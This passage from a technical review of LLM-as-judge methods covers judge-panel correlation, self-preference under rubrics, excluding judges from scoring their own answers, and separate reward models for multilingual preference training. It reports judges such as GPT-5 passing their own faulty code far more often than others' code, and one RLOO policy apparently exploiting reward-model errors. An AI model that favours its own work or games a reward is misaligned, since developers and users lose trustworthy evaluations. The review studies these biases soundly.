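The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently. On the three inference datasets, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the simulated one. A second estimator, which does not assume that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, gave 2.16 votes on MNLI, almost the same as Kish's formula.

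Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it would be with independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all make the same mistake. Disagreement was still informative, since the panel's accuracy was 90.9% on unanimous items and 63.1% on the rest.

Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

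Comparing the panel with the best judge is harsh, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%, which is the accuracy to expect from a judge picked at random. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, although Kohli explains the difference from their earlier study by saying they compared it with the average judge. Their figures for each member show much the same pattern as Kohli's, with the panel close to its best member.

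Nine effective votes is also too high a standard. On an ambiguous item, people often miss the majority label too, and this alone makes their errors correlate. When Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the human answers, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The panel's two votes fall short of even that range. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because the judges were worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

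### Thirty-two judges

A larger and newer panel gave almost the same number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 1,000 items from each of the same three inference datasets. They also ran a different panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human votes on its toxicity.

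They report Kish's formula as a check but prefer two other measures, which both use the full spread of human answers instead of only the most common one. One is the number of randomly drawn human labels whose average would match that spread as closely as the panel does. Suppose people split 60/30/10 over three labels and the panel splits 90/10/0. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. A single random human label has an expected squared error of 0.54, and the average of $m$ such labels has an expected squared error of $0.54/m$. The panel is therefore equivalent to 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, human labels.

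The other measure estimates how many different ways the judges depart from the human answers, and how many random human labels would show as much variety. It starts from a formula like Kish's but squares each correlation. Squaring turns 0.44 into 0.19, which would raise the count for nine judges from 2.0 to 3.5, so the higher figures in the last row of the table partly result from the method.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
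|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes (Kish) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Human labels with equal error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Human labels with equal variety | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The middle row is the most useful for a developer who wants to know how people would answer. Even when judges err in many different ways, their average can be far from the human answers. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise the values in that row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 on the inference datasets. The 32 judges had already reached at least 94% of those limits.

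By Kish's formula, the 32 judges had a mean correlation of about 0.49 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges. The larger panel had up to five models from one provider, so the difference does not show that newer models are more alike.

Li, Yu and Li found more promise in choosing the members carefully. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less with those of the rest. The best replacements raised variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they chose each panel from thousands of candidates using the same 1,000 items they scored it on, and 1.1 points is only 11 of those items. Some of the gain in accuracy is probably luck, and a developer would need fresh labelled items to find out how much.

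### What a panel can and cannot cancel

Arguments for panels mostly concern errors specific to one judge, which averaging reduces, while arguments against them mostly concern errors that all the judges share, which averaging does not reduce. Suppose one of three judges adds 12 points to its own answers, and all three add 6 points to any long answer. If that judge writes a long answer, the panel's average gives it 4 extra points for authorship and 6 for length. With nine judges who all favor long answers, the authorship bonus would fall to about 1.3 points, but the length bonus would still be 6.

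Majority voting also dilutes self-preference. Suppose a judge that always votes for its own answer sits on a panel with two outside judges, and the two answers in each pair are equally good. If the outside judges agree on 80% of pairs, favouring each answer in 40%, the biased judge decides only the remaining 20%. Its answers then win 60% of the time, compared with 100% if it judged alone. If the outside judges always agreed, its vote would never matter. Correlation between judges therefore makes one biased member easier to outvote, even though it makes extra votes nearly useless for accuracy.

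Verga and colleagues' spread of 2.2 points reflects this kind of dilution because it measures how unevenly a panel treats different models. Kohli and Li, Yu and Li measured errors on individual items, which judges from different companies often share. PRIMEAPE found the same limit, as a majority vote of five leading judges did no better than the best single judge. The tasks also differ, since checking an answer against a reference is close to text matching, while the inference datasets include many items on which people disagree.

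A panel dilutes self-preference but can still produce an unfair ranking. If every contestant has a related judge on the panel and all the judges show equal self-preference, the bonuses cancel out. A contestant with no related judge gets no bonus, as happened to Mistral's models in Verga and colleagues' tests.

### Yes-or-no criteria

A rubric breaks a judgement into separate criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas". Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubrics prevent self-preference, using 12 language models that both wrote and judged the answers. On two benchmarks, a program could check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as the one about commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judge had to predict whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests.

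The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of which are subjective. There was no program to check these, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large judges from five families as the reference.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

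| Judge and benchmark | Wrongly passes its own answers | Wrongly passes unrelated models' answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.3 |
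| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |

Objective criteria did not prevent the problem. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, though only two significantly so. GPT-5's ratio there is very uncertain because its answers failed only 32 criteria.

The ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench requires careful interpretation because GPT-5 rarely writes faulty code, and its remaining faults are subtle. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in most groups. It stayed above 5 when they compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time on tests that both had failed.

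These checks show that difficulty is not the whole explanation, but they do not rule out the "shared belief" that Mahbub and Feng describe. GPT-5 may pass its own faulty code because it repeats the misreading that produced the fault. GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's code than toward its own, with a ratio of 9.0. Either family favouritism or a shared misreading could explain this.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. Rubrics had no clear advantage over asking for a single score, and checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all together. Scoring on several criteria also reduced self-preference in Yang and colleagues' pairwise tests, mostly for one judge. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from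 84% to 92%, but the model's self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6.

To estimate which types of HealthBench criteria made self-preference stronger, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 211,872 verdicts in which a judge could have overrated the answer. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means that having written an answer raises a judge's odds of overrating it twice as much as it does for the comparison group. Themes are compared with criteria that have no theme, faults with desirable features, and the last two rows with criteria about accuracy.

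| Type of criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 37.7 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Describes a fault in the answer | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Grades the quality of communication | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.13 |
| Grades instruction-following | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.12 |

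Pombal and colleagues conclude that subjective topics such as communication are especially vulnerable to self-preference, but the evidence is mixed. The communication theme has the largest estimate but also an extremely wide interval, and judges show no more self-preference on criteria that grade how well an answer communicates than on those that grade accuracy. The effect of describing a fault is estimated more precisely, but it is small.

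Self-preference can change final scores enough to matter. After adjustment for each judge's strictness, GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference score, and the small Gemma 3 4B's was 10.9 points higher. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no difference.

A panel can also apply a rubric. When five large judges voted on each LiveCodeBench test, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the five members' ratios changed significantly. The LiveCodeBench panel still passed GPT-5's faulty code about four times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the other judges must often have missed the same faults.

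The researchers' analysis doesn't support their claim that accurate members drive the improvement from a panel. They found that the average of the members' individual ratios rises with accuracy, but they didn't relate accuracy to the ratio of the combined vote.

### Excluding a judge from its own answers

If a panel includes a judge that wrote one of the answers, the simplest rule is to ignore its verdict on that answer. This removes the judge's self-preference, while averaging only reduces it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about three places higher than the other seven judges did. If the rankings were averaged, Sol's own vote would still improve its position by about 0.4 places on this panel of eight, and by a full place on a panel of three.

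Pombal and colleagues provide indirect evidence that excluding related judges from a panel matters. The five judges behind their HealthBench reference included GPT-OSS-120B, so any leniency it showed toward its own answers could count as correct. Its self-preference ratio was 1.00 with that reference but rose to 1.26 when the researchers rebuilt the reference without any judge from its family, so its one vote in five had been enough to hide its self-preference. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, while the ratios of the ten other judges hardly changed.

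Excluding judges from scoring their own answers can introduce an error when the judges differ in strictness. Suppose three judges write equally good answers and none favours itself, but A gives every answer 5 points, B gives 7 and C gives 9. If each judge skips its own answer, A's answer averages 8, B's 7 and C's 6. The strictest judge ranks first because its low scores count only against the other answers. Developers can avoid this by adjusting each judge's scores for its general strictness before averaging them. In pairwise comparisons, they can exclude the judges that wrote the two answers, but this may leave a panel of three with only one judge for some pairs.

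The rule also has to cover models related to the judge. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass code from GPT-OSS-120B as code from unrelated models, so excluding GPT-5 only from judging its own answers would leave much of the favouritism. Whole families are easy to exclude when the model names reveal them, but other related models can be hard to identify when their training data is undisclosed.

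## Ranking multilingual preference data with a separate reward model

Panels and rubrics change how judges evaluate a finished model. Before training, a developer can also avoid using the evaluating judge to prepare the data, so that the policy does not learn that judge's preferences. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) did this for 23 languages. They ranked their preference data with a reward model from Cohere, their employer, and evaluated the trained policies with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

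### From English prompts to ranked pairs

Most languages have very little high-quality preference data, and earlier multilingual projects relied on translated English data. Translation tends to leave unnatural wording, known as translationese, which a policy can learn. Dang and colleagues wanted preference pairs that would train the policy to avoid it.

The researchers started with about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. They used a translation model, NLLB 3.3B, to translate the prompts into the 22 other languages of their policy, Aya 23 8B. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which is mainly proficient in English, answered the English version, and the researchers translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for many languages, answered the translated version directly. For example, a Turkish prompt had one answer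 translated from English and one written in Turkish. The reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer.

The researchers made four training sets from this material. Three had 50,000 prompts each. One of these was all in English, one was split evenly over five languages, and one was split over all 23. The fourth set had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total.

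They trained Aya 23 on each set with DPO and, separately, with RLOO, making two passes through the data. DPO used the ranked pairs. In RLOO, Aya 23 wrote two new answers to each prompt and the same reward model scored them. The answers from Command and Command R+ therefore affected only the DPO runs.

GPT-4 Turbo evaluated each trained policy against the original Aya 23 on 200 held-out instructions per language and, in 15 languages, on summaries. The researchers prompted it to choose the "least wrong" answer. A good answer had to be in the right language, respond to the request, make sense, and be grammatical and fluent. The judge wrote a one-sentence comparison before its verdict and could declare a tie. The researchers randomised the order of the answers.

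### The case for two models

Dang and colleagues say they separated the labeller from the judge because of "the known biases incurred by using the same model for both". They cite two papers, but neither isolates the effect of using one model in both roles. Verga and colleagues, who proposed the panel of three small judges, studied only evaluation and did not train a policy on a judge's rankings.

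The other paper, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), concerns the form of the feedback. GPT-3.5 rated single answers by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 1 to 7, and also chose between pairs of answers. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People and GPT-3.5 then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and choices.

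When people chose between pairs of answers, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated single answers, the choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead. Its gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5.0, which is too close to show an advantage for ratings. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. GPT-3.5 had also labelled the training data, but the same pattern with human evaluators suggests that the feedback format was responsible.

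Bansal and colleagues also report that the two forms of feedback disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, for both people and GPT-3.5. In most of these disagreements, one form gave a tie and the other gave a preference. The two forms favoured opposite answers in only 14% of pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5.

This finding points to an overlap that remains even when different models do the labelling and the evaluation. In the multilingual study, GPT-4 Turbo evaluated the policies by choosing between two responses. If Cohere trained its reward model on pairwise choices, as is usual, the labelling and the evaluation shared a format, which may have helped the trained policies.

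Li and colleagues' later work on preference leakage gives more direct evidence for separation, but they found much less leakage when the related model had only ranked the training answers. Separating the two roles is a sensible precaution, although the bias it prevents may be fairly small when the model only ranks answers.

### What separation changes

An invented example shows how separation works. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus the rater's private taste. Across answers, quality and taste are unrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.5. For each prompt, the labeller keeps the higher-scoring of two answers, and the policy learns to write answers like those the labeller keeps.

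The scores have a variance of 1.5 and so a standard deviation of 1.22. If they follow a bell curve, the higher of two scores is on average $1.22/\sqrt{\pi} = 0.69$ above the mean. Quality accounts for two thirds of the variance and therefore for two thirds of this gain:

$$0.69 \times \frac{1}{1.5} = 0.46, \qquad 0.69 \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} = 0.23$$

If the labeller is also the evaluating judge, it measures the full gain of 0.69, although a third of that, 0.23, reflects only the judge's taste. An independent reward model whose own taste also has a variance of 0.5 raises quality by the same 0.46. The responses also match the reward model's taste better, but not the judge's, so the judge measures a gain of 0.46. If the two tastes have a correlation of 0.5, the match with the judge's taste rises by half of 0.23, or 0.115.

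| Labeller | Gain in quality | Gain in the judge's taste | Gain the judge measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluating judge | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Independent reward model | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Reward model with correlated taste (0.5) | 0.46 | 0.115 | 0.58 |
| Independent reward model with stronger taste (variance 1.5) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The first three policies are equally good, but a developer who looked only at the judge's figures would wrongly prefer the first. Using a separate reward model makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't improve the policy. The last row shows a possible drawback. A reward model with stronger biases of its own labels the data less accurately, so the policy improves less, even though the judge measures the improvement correctly.

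### Win rates against the original model

All eight trained policies beat the original Aya 23. The table gives Dang and colleagues' win and loss percentages, averaged over the languages. Ties make up the rest.

| Training prompts | DPO, instructions | RLOO, instructions | DPO, summaries | RLOO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 | 52.5 / 41.6 | 58.0 / 35.8 |
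| 50,000 in 5 languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 | 50.5 / 43.4 | 65.1 / 30.2 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 | 53.0 / 40.9 | 70.7 / 25.3 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 | 56.7 / 37.5 | 68.9 / 26.7 |

RLOO did better than DPO with every training set. On the instructions, the gap was widest with the five-language set, where RLOO's wins exceeded its losses by 18.6 points and DPO's by 4.7. On the summaries, the gap was widest with 50,000 prompts in 23 languages, where the margins were 45.4 points for RLOO and 12.1 for DPO. RLOO also did better on the 18 languages that the five-language set left out, winning 54.9% of comparisons, while DPO won 43.3%.

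The three multilingual RLOO runs are harder to rank because their leads on the instructions, of 18.6, 16.0 and 16.4 points, are too similar to show which set was best. Each result comes from 4,600 comparisons, so the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 200 instructions are the same in every language.

The abstract combines results from two of these runs as if they belonged to one model. The 54.4% win rate against Aya 23 comes from the five-language run, while the win rate of at least 69.5% against three well-known open models comes from the run with 230,000 prompts. The policy from the latter run won 69.5% of comparisons with Gemma 1.1, 72.4% with Llama 3 and 77.5% with Mistral 7B, but the original Aya 23 had already won 62.1%, 66.6% and 69.0%, respectively. The three open models also lacked official support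 for many of the 23 languages. In English, the trained policy lost to Llama 3 by 59.0% to 37.5% and to Mistral by 57.5% to 36.5%.

Longer answers explain at most part of the results. The original model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO policy's 171 and the best DPO policy's 234. DPO may have gained from a judge's bias toward longer answers, but RLOO won more often even though its summaries were shorter.

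Scores on tests that need no judge barely changed. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy was 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On school maths problems, it fell from 36.6% to 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after RLOO. These results neither confirm nor contradict the win rates, since a policy can write better answers without becoming more accurate on such tests. The researchers report no human ratings of the trained policies, so the evidence for better answers comes from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

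### The decline of the largest RLOO run

Seven of the eight runs performed best at the end of training. The RLOO run with 230,000 prompts got significantly worse after half a pass through its data, so its results in the table come from an earlier checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect reward overoptimisation, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. They suggest that more languages and more prompts gave the policy more reward-model errors to exploit.

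Training length is an equally simple explanation for the decline. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts covers 115,000, slightly more than the 100,000 that each smaller run covered in two passes. The smaller runs may have avoided the decline only because they stopped sooner. One of them included all 23 languages, so the number of languages alone probably did not cause the decline.

The decline also shows why it helps to evaluate with a different model from the one that supplies the rewards. RLOO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, so a developer who also evaluated with that reward model could have seen the score rise while the answers got worse. The decline was visible in the evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, which had supplied none of the rewards.

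### Biases that separation leaves in place

Cohere made the reward model, both models that generated the answers, and the model being trained. If the reward model favours Cohere's style, training moves the model further toward that style. This bias would harm the training data more than the evaluation, because the evaluation's judge is an OpenAI model and there is no obvious reason it would favour Cohere's style.

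Favouritism toward Cohere also partly cancels within a pair, since both answers came from its models. It would not cancel completely, because translation had replaced the wording of one answer, while the other kept Command R+'s wording.

The reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one 91% of the time, and each of those pairs would train the policy to prefer the Command R+ answer. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking mostly labels which answer was translated. Part of this preference is surely justified, since stiff wording is a real fault and Command R+ was the stronger multilingual model. But Command R+ also wrote nearly all the untranslated answers, so we cannot tell from the pairs whether the low rankings came from the translation, the weaker content or the unfamiliar wording.

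GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, may well share the reward model's preference for untranslated text, because it is instructed to look for grammatical and fluent answers. If readers would accept a slightly stiff answer with better content, both models could overrate fluency in the same way. That would inflate the result, and the error could not be detected from the judge's verdicts.

This concern applies mainly to DPO. The RLOO policy had the higher win rates and never trained on the translated answers, so a bias against translated text in the pairs cannot explain the main result. However, the reward model could still have rewarded fluency in Aya 23's own answers.

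### Judges as labellers

Language-model judges labelled the answers in two influential datasets from 2023. GPT-4 scored the answers in one of them, UltraFeedback, a large English dataset. If a developer trains a policy on those scores and evaluates it on AlpacaEval 2.0 or MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the labeller and the judge come from the same model family.

Okapi, a project covering 26 languages other than English, used ChatGPT to rank its preference data. According to Dang and colleagues, the Okapi team translated English instructions, had the policy answer them, and translated the answers back into English for ChatGPT to rank. Ranking in English suited ChatGPT, but it ranked translations rather than the text users would read. Back-translation can turn a clumsy Vietnamese sentence into a smooth English one, or damage a good one. The resulting models did worse than later multilingual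 models with no preference training. Dang and colleagues blame the translated data, but Okapi also trained a separate model for each language, so its results do not show that judges are worse labellers than reward models.

### Labelling practice in 2025 and 2026

Newer projects often keep the prompts from older datasets and rank new answers to them. *Tower+* (2025), which describes translation-focused multilingual models, takes prompts from UltraFeedback and generates answers with its own model. A separate reward model, INF-ORM, then picks the best and worst answers to each prompt. The developers train on these pairs with WPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to answers the current policy is likely to generate.

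For translation itself, *Tower+* uses translations by earlier models that professional linguists corrected, and it treats each corrected version as better than the original. The linguists also compared some translations directly. *CAPO* (2025) uses corrections alone, with 800 training pairs divided equally among translation directions. It always ranks the corrected translation higher, so it needs no judge or reward model. This takes little extra work where such corrections already exist, but the model learns only the differences that editors care about.

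*CAPO* uses these corrections partly because earlier multilingual preference datasets, including the one by Dang and colleagues, were not public. Outsiders therefore could not re-rank the same pairs with another reward model to see how much the choice of labeller mattered.

Some developers still prefer a judge when they want to enforce written rules. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss multilingual model whose training uses scores from Qwen3-32B, which rates answers on controversial issues by how well they follow an eleven-article charter. The judge reads the charter in its prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model has learned one fixed set of preferences. Qwen3-32B also rewrites good answers into steadily worse ones, and the number of rewrites is treated as each answer's true score. Because the same model influences both the answers and the scores, an evaluation of the trained model on these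 issues would need a judge from outside the Qwen family.

In *CroCo*, the closest successor to the 2024 study, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and trained two policies, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. Each policy generated 64 answers to every prompt, so its preference pairs contain no translated answers and no text from another model. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was trained only on English preferences but was built on a multilingual model.

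The answer with the highest score became the chosen answer, and the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected answer. For example, if the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the rejected answer is the one scoring nearest to 6. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of 64 answers would score lower, so the method picks a poor answer but not always the worst.

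The labeller and the evaluation overlap again here, because one of the two judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, belongs to the same family as the reward model's base model. The other judge, Magistral Small, comes from Mistral. Both compared each DPO-trained policy with its original version, and the researchers adjusted the win rates for length. Averaging their published win rates across the seven languages gives the following, where 50% means no change.

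| Policy | Qwen judge, average | Qwen judge, range | Magistral judge, average | Magistral judge, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 56.2% | 53.8–58.4% | 54.2% | 51.1–56.9% |
| Tiny Aya | 61.0% | 55.5–66.3% | 51.8% | 47.4–54.9% |

Magistral measured a smaller gain in 13 of the 14 cases. It is also the weaker judge, and a judge that makes more random mistakes gives win rates closer to 50%. On a multilingual set of labelled pairs, the Qwen judge was right 90.8% of the time and Magistral 78.9%. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and the better policy should win a share $p$ of comparisons, the measured lead over 50% is

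$$(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The factor $2a-1$ is 0.82 for the Qwen judge and 0.58 for the Magistral judge, so leads measured with Magistral should be about 71% as large as those measured with Qwen. For EuroLLM, this predicts a lead of 4.4 points, close to the measured 4.2. For Tiny Aya, it predicts 7.8 points, but the measured lead was only 1.8.

The calculation is rough, because accuracy on one set of pairs may not carry over to another. Still, weaker judging alone does not seem to explain the result for Tiny Aya. The Qwen judge and the Qwen-based reward model may rate the same kinds of answers highly, or Magistral may give lower scores to something specific in Tiny Aya's new answers. Zhang and colleagues did not include human evaluation, which could have decided between these explanations.

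Tests with fixed answers show more modest gains than either judge. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 cases across the two ways of training (on one language or on all seven), by up to 3.6 points, and never lost more than 1.3. For Tiny Aya, the paper's text reports improvement in 11 of 14 cases, but its results table shows only seven improvements, none larger than 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from having the reward model rank new answers during training. On Danish tasks, ordinary DPO raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while the online version left it within 0.2 points of the original. Dang and colleagues had found that an online method, RLOO, clearly outperformed DPO. The results may differ because Dang and colleagues took their DPO pairs from Command and Command R+, so only RLOO trained Aya 23 on its own answers. Zhang and colleagues used EuroLLM's own answers in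 both versions, and the gains were generally smaller when they trained it on pairs written by Tiny Aya instead. Their online trial is only weak evidence against online training, because it covered one language and used fewer answers per prompt.

### Consulting a judge on uncertain pairs

A developer can also combine the two kinds of labeller. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to rank most pairs and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower judge that reasons before giving a verdict.

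The method needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model is poorly suited to providing one. Its training fixes only the differences between scores, so two copies can give the same answer very different scores and still rank answers identically. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a model that takes both answers together as input and estimates the difference in their scores directly. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 6,766 human-labelled pairs.

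An added layer compares the reward model's internal representation of each new pair with those of the training pairs. It produces an uncertainty value that is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones. Pairs with uncertainty above a chosen threshold go to the judge. The reward model still ranks familiar pairs whose answers are almost equal in quality, since people may disagree about them and a stronger judge could add little.

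The table shows accuracy on two sets of labelled pairs. RM-Bench is the harder set because its wrong answers often have the more attractive style. For comparison, the researchers also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
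| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting them still took less total time than random selection for about the same accuracy. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9% of pairs took 245 seconds in total and gave 89.2% accuracy. Random selection needed 42% of the pairs and 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

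The benefit for a trained policy was smaller. Xu and colleagues used the mixed labeller in RLOO, with four answers to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. RLOO needs only the differences between scores, so they could convert each judge verdict to a large positive difference, a large negative one, or zero for a tie. On Arena-Hard, the policy's win rate rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% when the judge ranked some random pairs, and 29.8% when it ranked a similar number of the most uncertain pairs (18% of the total). The gain from 28.1% to 29.8% equals eight or nine of the benchmark's 500 questions.

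The study reports no multilingual tests, although the method could be most useful, and most expensive, in that setting. Many pairs in Yoruba or Maltese would probably be unlike the training data of an English reward model, so more of them would go to the judge. Using the judge more also brings back some of the overlap between ranking and evaluation that a separate reward model removes. In the invented example above, suppose the evaluating judge ranks a random fifth of the pairs and an independent reward model ranks the rest. The judge's taste would then rise by a fifth of 0.23, or about 0.05. Xu and colleagues kept the two roles separate by using each benchmark's own judge for evaluation. A multilingual project could do the same with a third model that had ranked none of the training pairs.

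## What agreement between a reward model and a judge shows

A separate reward model only helps if it ranks answers well, and few languages have human labels to test it on. One of the two pieces of evidence Dang and colleagues had for theirs was its score of 88.2 on RewardBench, which put it fourth on the leaderboard, but RewardBench is in English. A high RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee similar results on other tests. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists another reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench but agreed with people on only 76.6% of a different test.

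For the other languages, Dang and colleagues checked how often their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo, the judge that evaluated the trained policies. If the two usually ranked answers the same way, the reward model was about as good a labeller as the judge by the judge's own standard, but their agreement doesn't show that the rankings were correct.

### Agreement in 23 languages

The two raters compared answers by Command and Command R+ to 512 randomly chosen instructions per language from Dolly, a public dataset. An agreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an agreement rate of 87.3% on 512 pairs, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way.

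| Language | Agreement | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.9% | ±2.8 |
| Vietnamese | 88.7% | ±2.7 |
| Turkish | 84.4% | ±3.1 |
| Portuguese | 91.0% | ±2.5 |
| German | 85.5% | ±3.0 |
| Average of 23 languages | 87.3% | ±0.6 |

Only the 6.6-point gap between Portuguese and Turkish is clearly too large to be chance. The 5.5-point gap between Portuguese and German is borderline, because five languages give ten comparisons, and one gap among ten may look large by chance. English does not differ reliably from any of the other four languages, so these figures provide no evidence that the two raters agree less outside English.

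Dang and colleagues describe the sample as 512 responses per language. If these formed only 256 pairs, the margins of error would grow to about 4 points, and even the gap between Portuguese and Turkish would be borderline.

The other 18 languages have no individual published figures, but the averages imply a mean agreement of about 87.2% for them. This mean could hide a serious failure in one language. If the reward model and the judge agreed on only 70% of pairs in Hindi, for example, the mean would fall by just one point.

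### Ties

GPT-4 Turbo declared a tie on 3.1% of the pairs, whereas the reward model's two scores are practically never identical. Dang and colleagues do not report whether they left the ties out, counted them as disagreements or counted each as half an agreement. If the 87.3% agreement rate counts ties as disagreements, leaving them out would raise it to 90.1%. If it leaves them out, counting them as disagreements would lower it to 84.6%.

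Either way, changing the rule moves the rate by just under 3 points, about as much as the sampling margin for one language. If ties count as disagreements, GPT-4 Turbo could also have caused part of the gap between Portuguese and Turkish by declaring more ties in Turkish. Human raters' tie rates vary widely by language. In the seven-language benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called 2.0% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs a tie on overall quality.

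In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and people agreed on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs with ties included and on 99.7% with ties excluded. They chose opposite answers in only nine pairs. But the pairs were very easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. Almost any competent rater would agree with people on such pairs, so a high agreement rate means little without some measure of how hard the pairs were.

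### Agreement by chance

Dang and colleagues' pairs may have been easy in a similar way, because one answer came from the stronger multilingual model and the other had usually been translated. Cohen's kappa can show how much this matters, but its value depends on how one labels the verdicts.

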